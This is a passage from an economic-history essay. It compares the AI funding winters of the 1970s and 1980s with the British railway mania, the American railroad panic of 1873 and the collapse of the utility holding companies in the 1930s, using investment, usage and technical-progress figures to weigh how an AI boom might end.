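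The objection that Perez chose the revolutions herself, and that there are only five, is harder to answer. Her interview lists three past golden ages. Under Laplace's rule, three successes in three cases would give a fourth an 80% chance, but she drew the cases from technologies already known to have transformed the economy. She has also changed the timing. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, her 2002 book placed the turning point of the computing revolution at the dot-com crash. By 2019 she had added the 2008 crisis and was comparing that period to the 1930s, with two frenzies and still no golden age.

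Perez defends her model by saying she never offered it as a forecasting device. She calls it a "stylized narrative", useful for exploring history, and stresses that every revolution is unique. That is reasonable for a historian, but a model that can accommodate a second frenzy, and perhaps a third, cannot be used to date an AI crash in the late 2020s or estimate its odds.

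## The AI funding cuts of the 1970s and late 1980s

In the 1960s AI researchers had almost nothing to sell, so they depended on sponsors. The main American sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. Congress renamed it DARPA in 1972, adding "Defense" as a reminder that the money was for defense. In Britain the main sponsor was the Science Research Council, which paid for university science.

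AI's first funding was private. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and researchers at Bell Labs and IBM did some of the earliest work. But according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, IBM soon lost interest, and its staff argued against broad support for AI in an internal report of about 1960. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 and turned a few small projects into a large field. Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford and the university that became Carnegie Mellon. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific goals.

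ARPA asked for little in return for its funding. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, recalled that in the 1960s his group at Carnegie Mellon described its plans to ARPA only in general terms, then did what it thought right with the money (quoted in Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002).

These terms were generous, but they left the field exposed. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI researchers needed large, expensive computers, that a handful of well-connected laboratories got most of the money, and that nobody had a product that might attract other sponsors. Machine translation researchers had already lost their support from American agencies, which quickly dried up after a scientific panel delivered a damning review of their progress in 1966.

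### DARPA tightens its terms

AI's funding trouble began with the Vietnam War. In 1969, when many Americans thought the military had too much influence over university science, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

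Around the same time, Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own line in the budget. He then had to justify that line to the Defense Department and Congress, so he asked researchers for more reports and tangible results, which made them feel constrained. But the National Research Council found that AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much".

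George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, went further by asking the same six questions about every proposal, including what was new in it, how to measure success and what the milestones were. When a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions, he called that irresponsible. He also encouraged the development of Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. These machines became one of the main products of the 1980s boom.

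Roland and Shiman give the best available figures for Heilmeier's changes. In the early 1970s, about 60% of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied research. Under Heilmeier these shares roughly swapped while the total stayed flat, so funding for basic research fell by about a third and funding for applied research grew by about half. These figures cover all the office's computing research, not only AI. Inflation was high, so a flat budget also bought less each year. DARPA's whole budget fell steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976 and had not regained its 1970 level by 1979.

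Funding pressure eased at the end of the decade. Robert Kahn became head of the computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had reached $82 million.

### The speech programme

DARPA's best-known cut of the 1970s ended its speech research. Roberts started the programme in 1971, against the advice of a scientific committee. According to Roberts, the committee's chairman said making a computer understand human speech would be impossible. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

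He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to meeting the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled beforehand exactly how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without paying for the second five years.

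J.C.R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office twice, later said the speech project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device. DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

Vague goals made this kind of dispute more likely. When a programme's managers and researchers have not agreed on what success means, a sponsor under pressure to save money can easily call a partial success a failure. DARPA seems to have learned from this, because when it returned to speech research, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

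### The Lighthill report

Britain's cuts followed a review of the field that the Science Research Council commissioned from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

In his 1973 review, Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and research into how the brain works, but he opposed ambitious projects that tried to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics. He argued that AI's successes came from older disciplines and that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Wilson, 2025, *NLP Meets the World*).

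*AI winter* (2021), a blog post by A Medley of Potpourri, gives the usual account of what followed. It describes the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, with work continuing only at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, until the government's £350 million Alvey programme began funding AI again in 1983. "Complete dismantling" must be an exaggeration, since Essex and Sussex are both in England. Edinburgh also continued its AI research, although its laboratory had been the target. If the rest of the account is right, British AI research had little funding for about ten years and survived at very few universities, a more severe downturn than any in the American record.

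Historians disagree about how much the Lighthill report affected the United States. In response to it, the Defense Department set up a panel that included leading AI researchers, and the panel raised some of the same criticisms. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), home of the robot Shakey. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country". DARPA was already under pressure to show military results, so it might well have made the same cuts without the report.

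### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s and that the first AI winter never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 23% a year during what most accounts treat as the worst years. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in books throughout the decade.

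Haigh attributes the story of a 1970s AI winter to people at the elite laboratories, who felt the changes at DARPA most and were also the most likely to give speeches and write memoirs. Many more people worked on AI at universities that had never had a large DARPA contract. He thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly histories to spread the idea.

The budgets mostly support his view. The three big laboratories kept most of their money, and the total budget of DARPA's computing office stayed flat. Even the office's funding for basic research fell by only about a third, well short of the 50% fall in investment needed to count as an AI winter.

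Membership figures are weaker evidence than they look, though, because joining a society costs little and SIGART's members included people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Such a group can triple in size while research funding falls. Haigh accepts that researchers at the most visible laboratories may have suffered, and they remembered it that way. Wilson notes that Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading AI researchers, spoke of a winter in the 1970s, so the idea did not start online.

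Roland and Shiman use the heading "AI Autumn" for these years, which seems about right for the United States. Britain may have had a real winter, but the evidence is limited. If the 1970s don't count as a winter, the base rate of AI booms ending in winters is lower.

James Hendler, a computer scientist whose account Wilson summarises, gives the American cuts a larger role, arguing that they helped cause the winter of the 1980s. He says they took five to ten years to have their full effect because researchers first finished the projects that sponsors had already approved. This is hard to believe because federal money for AI was growing fast by the mid-1980s. The cuts could still have done delayed harm by reducing the number of people trained in AI. Firms in the 1980s could not find enough specialists, which was one reason their AI projects cost so much.

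### Selling expertise

The 1980s boom grew out of research that had continued through the 1970s. Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford built programs called expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. A separate component, the inference engine, applied those rules to each case. Mycin, for example, helped doctors diagnose blood infections.

Because the rules were separate, developers could remove Mycin's medical rules and add rules for another subject. They called the empty program a shell. To fill it, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote draft rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert to find out what went wrong. Feigenbaum claimed a few hundred rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional.

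*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies sold expert systems as a way to replace scarce and expensive experts. Their favourite example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a minicomputer maker. DEC's customers could order machines in many combinations, and staff had to check that the parts in each order were compatible. The first version of XCON had 480 rules. A rule could, for example, add the right cable to any order that included a certain disk drive. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but nobody outside the company seems to have audited that figure.

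Large firms such as IBM, General Electric, General Motors and Texas Instruments also built expert systems for their own use. Specialist companies sold them shells and advice. Peter Hart, who had worked on SRI's robot before ARPA's funding for it ran out, moved into expert systems and co-founded one of these specialist companies. He remembered about one new such company forming each week.

Other companies sold the computers. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) both grew out of MIT, and Texas Instruments and Xerox competed with them. Their machines had special processors that ran Lisp efficiently and came with sophisticated tools for writing AI programs, but they were very expensive.

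### How large was the market?

The AI winter of the 1970s was a collapse in a field with little revenue, but that is only partly true of the 1980s winter. In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator (2026) puts commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985. That was roughly six times the $157 million the federal government spent on AI research that year.

Investment can include venture capital and what firms spent on their own staff, so sales of AI products were probably well below $1 billion. Sales data are better for the 1990s, when the North American market for expert systems was worth roughly $250 million a year. The National Research Council reports that this was about 70% of the commercial AI market, which implies a total of around $360 million. Sales were presumably higher at the peak of the boom, but it is unclear by how much.

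Some of the AI companies' revenue also depended on government money. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing programme, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed plan to build intelligent computers. DARPA gave about 60% of the funds to industry, and the programme attracted venture capital to AI companies. Research laboratories bought most of the specialised hardware, according to Senator. Some of the customers lost when the Lisp machine market collapsed had been spending public research money.

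Demand in the 1980s therefore came from two sources. Large companies paid for expert systems, hoping to save money, and the government paid for research and, indirectly, for some of the computers. Demand from both weakened within a few years of each other.

### Why the customers stopped

Expert systems cost far more to maintain than buyers had expected, because staff had to rewrite the rules whenever products, prices or regulations changed. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost DEC $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which DEC could afford if the systems really saved $40 million. A firm with a tenth of DEC's savings and half of its upkeep would have come out only about $1 million ahead. Companies that had bought the systems to reduce their need for experts also had to hire specialists to maintain them, and a shortage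 of those specialists pushed up their wages.

The systems were also brittle, giving unreliable answers when a case fell at the edge of their rules or outside them, and they could not learn from experience. Many automated only a small part of a job. Senator points out that a program that solved medical diagnosis would save doctors little time, because they spend little of it on diagnosis. In a business such as an airline, several people handle the same booking over several days, so the database matters more than the AI.

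Companies that sold shells also left customers to gather the knowledge, which was the most expensive part of an expert system. Buyers wanted finished products for their own industry. The main vendors declined slowly. Carnegie Group was sold in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999. Teknowledge, one of the best known, stopped operating between 2007 and 2010.

The Lisp machine makers Symbolics and LMI collapsed partly because cheaper computers improved. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger group of customers. As these machines improved, companies could run expert systems on them, and later on personal computers, without buying special hardware. Developers also moved from Lisp to languages such as C.

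Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that most companies use to store and search their records. Both came out of university and company laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world, so corporate buyers were clearly still willing to spend money on new software in the late 1980s. They stopped buying expert systems because most firms could not build the skills to use them well. No credit crunch or general fall in computer spending is needed to explain the decline.

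At the 1984 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's programme would fail, the start-ups would close, large companies would lose interest, and the backlash would mean that "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". McDermott called this unlikely, but Haigh thinks it had largely come true by the end of the decade.

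### Strategic Computing

DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on Strategic Computing, a program to develop a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA's managers assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster.

The National Research Council reports federal spending on AI research for 1984 to 1988, both with and without Strategic Computing. The difference between the two totals is the programme's own spending on AI.

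| Federal funding for AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| All other programmes | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Total | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA's share of the total, including Strategic Computing | 78 | 112 | 179 | 180 | 187 |

Total federal AI funding grew by 60% in 1986, then by 2% in 1987 and 7% in 1988. Strategic Computing's AI spending fell by about a fifth in 1987, during a budget crisis at the programme, but recovered the next year. The second AI winter is usually dated from 1987, but the federal government was still increasing its AI budget in 1988, so private customers seem to have cut their spending first.

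Within these totals, DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. The agency abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office that year, thought nobody could plan a technology as complex as machine intelligence, and compared the programme to a swimmer fighting the current. He wanted to fund technologies that were already advancing. Expert systems weren't, so he withdrew support from them, and the programme increasingly favoured faster computers.

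Roland and Shiman calculate that DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, almost exactly what it had planned. But the programme's purpose changed from machine intelligence to high-performance computing. DARPA let it end quietly in June 1993.

Deeper cuts came in the 1990s. DARPA's budget for basic research in the information sciences, which included AI, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. DARPA still funded applied work, including one programme for intelligent systems and software that received about $60 million in 1995.

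### Where expert systems went

Expert-system methods survived mostly as parts of other products. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their software. NASA's CLIPS, a tool for writing rule-based programs, drew on one of the commercial expert-system shells. Many firms dropped the name "expert system", which had raised expectations too high, and called their programs knowledge-based systems.

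Some companies also did well from the original idea. Gensym, co-founded in 1986 by a former member of MIT's AI laboratory, built a substantial business on a tool for developing intelligent systems. Trilogy's founders later used what they had learned about XCON to sell software that helped firms configure and market their products. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and developers were building many smaller ones into other software.

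The American armed forces also benefited from AI, using a planning system called DART to organise the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to an AAAI report, a former head of ARPA said that DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. That claim is generous, and a former head of the agency has an interest in defending its spending.

### Money, use and progress in the 1970s

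American AI research lost perhaps a third of its basic funding at DARPA for about five years, along with most of its funding for speech and much of it for robotics. Britain probably lost more funding, and for longer. Few people outside the laboratories used AI, so the cuts could not have reduced its use much.

Technical progress slowed most in the areas that lost their sponsor, but it did not stop. Feigenbaum's group worked on Mycin from 1972 to 1980, almost exactly the years of the supposed winter, and the program became the model for the commercial expert-system shells of the 1980s. Speech research continued at IBM, which James and Janet Baker joined in 1975 after working on the subject as doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon. Instead of giving the computer rules of grammar, they used a statistical method that predicted which words were likely to follow one another. Their approach soon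 outperformed its rivals.

The larger difficulty was that researchers had promised more than their methods could deliver. Many of the problems they chose, including planning and game playing, became unmanageable as they grew, because the number of possibilities to search rose too fast. More money would have paid for more computers and researchers, but it probably would not have solved this problem.

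### Money, use and progress after the 1980s

Private investment must have fallen steeply once the Lisp-machine makers and shell vendors lost their customers, although reliable yearly totals are hard to find. Federal funding first levelled off and then fell in the areas closest to basic research. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

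The use of AI shrank less than investment in it. Firms still ran thousands of expert systems a decade after the peak, but they built fewer prominent new ones. AAAI's conference on AI applications already in service accepted 30 papers in 1989, its first year, and 16 in 1993. AI also spread inside ordinary software, where customers did not notice it. The United States granted about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although changes to the rules on patenting algorithms explain part of the increase.

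Progress on expert systems largely stalled, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. But speech recognition improved greatly during the worst years of the second winter, with government money and much faster computers. The Bakers left IBM, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. In 1988 they demonstrated a personal-computer system that recognised 8,000 words if the user paused between them. By 1997 they were selling one that recognised 23,000 words in continuous speech.

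According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM, AI became more pluralistic after researchers lost confidence in the approaches that had dominated it, such as expert systems. Some turned to programs that learned from data instead of relying on hand-written rules. These included neural networks, which leading AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s had left out or dismissed in a couple of sentences. Researchers who worked on neural networks usually called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, because "artificial intelligence" still referred to the methods that had failed.

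## The railway and electricity busts

Railway companies and electric utilities had customers, which the AI laboratories of the 1970s mostly lacked. When investors stopped paying for expansion, a railway could keep running trains on its existing track and selling tickets. British railways in the 1840s, American railroads in the 1870s and American electricity in the 1930s show how much having customers protected these industries.

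### Britain's railway mania

Britain's first modern railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Private individuals provided practically all the money for British railways, while governments elsewhere helped pay for theirs, according to Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Parliament had to authorise each line, because companies needed legal power to make landowners sell. It authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. About 2,400 miles were open in 1845, so Parliament approved three times the length of the existing network in 1845 and 1846.

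Investors had some reason for confidence. The railway boom of the 1830s had looked like a failure for a few years, then paid well once the lines opened. Established railways were also raising their dividends. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, found that prospectuses for 85 new lines led investors to expect dividends averaging 7.9% a year.

Shares in the new lines also cost little at first. A subscriber paid a deposit of about a tenth of the full price and owed the rest, which the company collected in instalments, known as calls, as it built the line. Suppose a share has a full price of £20 and a subscriber has paid £2. If investors come to value a fully paid share at £22, the subscriber's partly paid share is worth about £4, because its owner still owes £18. A 10% rise in the value of the railway has doubled the subscriber's money, and a 10% fall would have wiped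 it out.

Campbell tested whether investors really priced the shares this way, by comparing fully paid and partly paid shares in the same companies. The expected relationship is:

price of fully paid share = price of partly paid share + U × e^((q − r)t)

Here U is the money still owed, t the time until it is due, r the interest rate and q the dividend rate. The formula held for almost every pair. It also explains much of the excitement of 1845, when subscribers to new lines made an average of 107% on the first day of trading. Campbell estimates that they would have made about 7% if they had paid in full at the start.

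By the end of 1845, 186 new railway companies had shares on the London Stock Exchange. Subscribers had promised them £158.0 million but had paid £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of the lines. The unpaid £142 million was more than a quarter of Britain's GDP for the year.

### The calls come in

Companies had to give 21 days' notice of a call for payment. Shareholders who missed it owed interest, and after two months the company could sue them or declare their shares forfeit. Those without spare cash could borrow or sell some shares to pay the calls on others. Campbell studied 971 calls between 1843 and 1850 and found that in the week of a call, a share did 9.7% worse on average than the railway market. Over five weeks the gap was 4.7%, so about half the fall was temporary. In 1848 The Economist described "constantly an increasing number of sellers, and a constantly diminishing number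 of buyers".

A railway shareholder who owed £18 on a £20 share was in much the same position as someone who had borrowed the money. Payden & Rygel, an investment firm, argues that the railway bubble wasn't about debt, because it was funded mainly by shares. This is largely true for the companies themselves, since loans made up only about 22% of the capital they had raised by the end of 1849.

Credit also became scarce. The harvest failed in England and Ireland, and paying for imported food drained gold from the Bank of England. The law tied the Bank's note issue to its gold, so the Bank tightened credit, according to *Crisis Chronicles*, a financial history series from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The commercial crisis followed in 1847, the year railway construction peaked.

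Share prices had started falling two years earlier. The index of railway shares in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) fell from 1,984 on 8 August 1845 to 1,623 at the end of that November. By 19 April 1850 it was at 673, down 66% from August 1845. A different index, in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), fell 64%. The Campbell and Turner index had roughly doubled during the boom, so its lowest point was about 30% below its level when the boom began.

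Odlyzko's figures for investment, track and revenue move quite differently from share prices:

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Investment as share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 7.5 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
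| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 11.4 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 1.2% | 8,707 | 22.0 | 2,527 |

Railway investment didn't fall below half its 1847 peak until 1850, five years after share prices began to fall. By 1852 it was down 78%, and in 1860 it was still only a quarter of its peak level. Campbell uses older estimates that put the peak at 6.7% of GDP instead of 7.3%, but the difference doesn't matter much here.

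Building went on for so long because shareholders had already spent a great deal of money on half-finished lines and, as Odlyzko explains, completing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. This mainly helped the lines that had started early. According to Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, the official survey of the railways for 1858, companies had by then opened 88% of the mileage that Parliament approved in 1845, 49% of the 1846 mileage and 23% of the 1847 mileage. More than 40% of the track approved in those three years had not opened a decade later, and most of it never did.

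Railway employment also shifted from construction to operation. In May 1848 about 188,000 people were building railways and 53,000 were running them. By mid-1852 the number building them had fallen by four-fifths, to 36,000, while the number running them had risen to 68,000.

### Passengers kept coming

Railway use never fell during the bust. Revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, and the first decline, after the financial panic of 1857, was only about 1%. Passengers tripled from 24.7 million in 1842 to 72.9 million in 1850, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018). Freight grew from 5 or 6 million tons to 38 million. In 1858 the railways carried 139 million passengers, nearly twice as many as in 1850, although investment had been low for most of that time.

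Part of this growth came from opening more track. Revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 and did not regain its old level until 1856. The new lines ran through places with less traffic, and Odlyzko found that revenue on the established lines seems to have held up or even grown. So the railways had kept their customers, but had fewer of them per mile of track than investors had expected.

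The new railways also cost more than promised. Promoters told investors that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Odlyzko finds that costs were 50–100% higher and that the new lines mostly brought in £1,000–1,500. Running the trains took roughly half of revenue. On the promised figures, that would have left about £1,000 a mile, a 5% return. At the midpoints of Odlyzko's ranges, £1,250 of revenue and £35,000 of cost, the return was under 2%.

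Actual dividends were similar. Galton gives an average of 1.88% on ordinary shares in 1849 and 1.83% in 1850, when government bonds paid about 3%. The average reached 3.05% in 1853 and 3.60% in 1857. By then, companies short of cash had also raised money through loans and preference shares, whose holders were paid before ordinary shareholders. Loans and preference shares grew from 31% of railway capital in 1849 to 44% in 1858.

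### Who lost

Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway had once risen from £50 to £120, but at the end of 1849 they were worth £20. Charles Darwin did better, but shares in his main holding, the London and North Western, had lost about 55% from their peak. Many people blamed George Hudson, the most powerful railway manager of the day, who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them, and the arithmetic above supports this.

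Most of the people who lost money were not the gullible small savers of popular legend. In the parliamentary lists of subscribers to new lines that Campbell and Turner studied, merchants promised 30.7% of the money, gentlemen, nobles and officers 34.3%, and women and clergymen together 1.2%. About a quarter of Members of Parliament subscribed. The lists are imperfect evidence of who lost money, because subscribers could sell their shares at a profit in 1845, and less is known about the buyers.

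A common defence of the mania is that at least Britain got its railways. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles, and found them "less sanguine". One reason for doubt is that rival companies planned the network piecemeal. Odlyzko says historians have since argued that a more efficient system was possible, though he adds that this is hindsight.

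Investors returned to railways after the 1840s mania. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom that added about as much mileage. This later boom relied on obscure accounts and new kinds of financing, which may be how promoters overcame the memory of the earlier losses.

### Did railway technology improve?

Britain's figures are better evidence that railways spread than that they improved. The journey from London to Edinburgh fell from two days in 1835 to under 12 hours in 1850, according to Payden & Rygel, but most of that gain came from having a railway at all. Odlyzko finds that the average cost of the network did not decline after the collapse. Lines authorised after 1848 were cheaper to build, at an average of £10,500 a mile against £34,243 for the whole network, but many of them were short, single-track rural branches. Engineers seem to have been building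 cheaper kinds of railway more than they were finding cheaper ways to build the same kind.

Improvements in railway technology did not depend on yearly railway investment the way AI progress depends on compute. A locomotive maker could design a better engine for a tiny fraction of the cost of laying a main line.

### The American panic of 1873

American railroads relied more on bonds. After the Civil War they borrowed heavily from investors at home and in Europe. Governments also gave many of them land along their routes, which they could sell or borrow against. They laid about 33,000 miles of new track between 1868 and 1873.

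The best-known seller of these bonds was Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker known for selling Union war bonds to ordinary households. In 1870 he agreed to finance the Northern Pacific, a line planned from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast through country with very few settlers. Its bonds paid 7.3%, a high rate for the time, but still didn't attract enough buyers. As construction went on, Cooke's bank lent the railroad its own funds. European investors also grew more cautious after a stock market crash in Vienna in May 1873. Cooke's bank closed on 18 September, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days.

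EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) attributes the American railroad bust to more bonds being for sale than investors wanted. Building probably fell so much sooner than in Britain because nobody had to buy the next American bond, whereas British shareholders in 1846 were legally required to pay the next call on their shares. American companies laid about 7,400 miles of track in 1872, 5,200 in 1873, 2,600 in 1874 and 1,600 in 1875, a fall of 78% in three years. Building then stayed between about 2,300 and 2,600 miles a year until 1878, reached 5,000 in 1879 and passed its 1872 peak in 1881.

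Of the country's 364 railroads, 89 went bankrupt, including the Northern Pacific in 1875. A reorganised company finished its line in 1883. Bondholders who had expected a fixed income often had to accept new securities worth less than the old ones. American share prices, mostly those of railroads, fell by nearly half between 1873 and 1877.

Bankrupt railroads rarely stopped running. A court usually appointed a receiver to operate the railroad while its creditors argued over what they were owed. A line that couldn't pay interest could often still cover its fuel and wages. Freight traffic grew from about 12 billion ton-miles in 1870 to about 32 billion in 1880.

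Railroads' total receipts, however, fell by about a tenth between 1873 and 1877, because competing lines cut their rates and prices were falling across the economy. National freight estimates are reliable only for the start and end of the decade, so traffic may have dipped in one of the worst years, though not for long if it tripled over the ten years.

Technical progress is easier to see in the United States than in Britain. Steel rails lasted much longer than iron ones and could carry heavier trains. The price of steel rails fell from about $120 a ton in 1873 to little more than $40 in 1878, much faster than prices in general, and by 1880 about 30% of American track was steel. The slump in railroad building probably helped lower the price, because steelmakers had to compete for fewer orders. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, patented in 1872, also spread during these years.

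WBUR's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) reports that the parallels between this boom and the present one in AI make the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed nervous. In both, he sees a flood of private capital into new infrastructure. That is a good reason to fear a financial crisis, but the traffic figures give little reason to expect people to stop using what was built.

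### Insull and the holding companies

By the late 1920s most American city homes had electricity, and factories had largely made the switch from steam that Paul David described. Local utilities were usually monopolies with steady income, which made them attractive to lenders. Financiers therefore bought them up through holding companies, whose main business was owning shares in other companies. Some of these owned other holding companies, several layers deep. By 1932 the eight largest groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry.

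Layers of ownership let investors at the top control many dollars' worth of power stations with each dollar of their own. They also multiplied gains and losses, much as partly paid shares had. Suppose a local utility has $100 million of equipment, financed with $80 million of bonds and preference shares that cost 6% a year and $20 million of ordinary shares. If it earns $6.8 million, it pays $4.8 million to the holders of its bonds and preference shares and has $2 million left for ordinary shareholders. A holding company now buys all the ordinary shares for $20 million, of which it borrows $16 million at 6%. After paying $0.96 million in interest, it keeps about $1 million, a return of 26% on its own $4 million. If the utility's earnings then drop by 15%, to $5.78 million, the utility can still pay its lenders and supply power, but almost nothing reaches the holding company's owners. If a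 second holding company had borrowed to buy the first, it would go bankrupt.

Samuel Insull built one of the largest of these groups from Chicago. His companies sold shares to hundreds of thousands of people, including many of their own customers and employees. In 1930 he paid more than $50 million to buy out a rival investor, Cyrus Eaton, borrowing most of it from banks, with shares in his companies as security. As share prices fell, the banks demanded more shares, until he had none left. His main holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932. Insull fled to Europe and was brought back to face trial in 1934, but juries acquitted him. The big Chicago utilities at the bottom of his group kept operating throughout.

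Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into bankruptcy or receivership. The Dow Jones index of utility shares fell by nearly 90% from 1929 to 1932 and did not regain its 1929 high until the 1960s.

### Less building, slightly less power

Utilities cut construction almost as fast as the railroads had, but their electricity output changed much less. The spending figures here are rounded to the nearest $100 million.

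| Year | Utilities' capital spending ($ billion) | Electricity generated (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 0.9 | 92 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 91 |
| 1931 | 0.6 | 87 |
| 1932 | 0.3 | 79 |
| 1933 | 0.1 | 82 |
| 1934 | 0.1 | 87 |
| 1935 | 0.2 | 95 |

Capital spending on electricity fell by more than 80% from its peak. Electricity output fell by 14% between 1929 and 1932, while industrial production fell by almost half in the same slump. By 1935, electricity output was above its 1929 level. Factories accounted for most of the fall in demand. The average household with electricity used more each year until 1932, and by 1935 used about a third more than in 1929.

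Utilities' capital spending stayed low after customers returned, and the simplest explanation is spare capacity. They had finished several large stations just as demand fell, so they could meet the recovery without building much. Their generating capacity hardly changed between 1932 and 1935, while output rose by a fifth. The companies also blamed politics. The federal government began selling its own power through the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, and in 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act. The Act placed holding companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission and required most of the groups to break up into single regional systems. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Annual capital spending did not return to its 1930 level until after the Second World War, though wartime controls also held it back.

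### Slower progress in power stations

The coal burned per unit of electricity is a reasonable measure of technical progress in power stations. American utilities burned about 3 pounds per kilowatt-hour in 1920, 1.7 in 1929 and a little under 1.5 in 1935. The amount fell by about 6% a year in the 1920s and by 2–3% a year in the slump from 1929 to 1935, when electricity use dipped and then recovered. If AI followed the same pattern, the slowdown would count as a plateau.

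The bust probably caused only part of the slowdown. The easiest gains may already have been made by 1929, since the rate of improvement had been slowing during the 1920s. The average also covers old stations as well as new ones, and with demand low, utilities could leave their worst stations idle, which made the average look better. Generator size is clearer evidence of a stall at the frontier. The State Line plant near Chicago started up a 208-megawatt generator in 1929, the largest in the world. Utilities with idle stations had little reason to order a larger one, and nobody built one until the 1950s.

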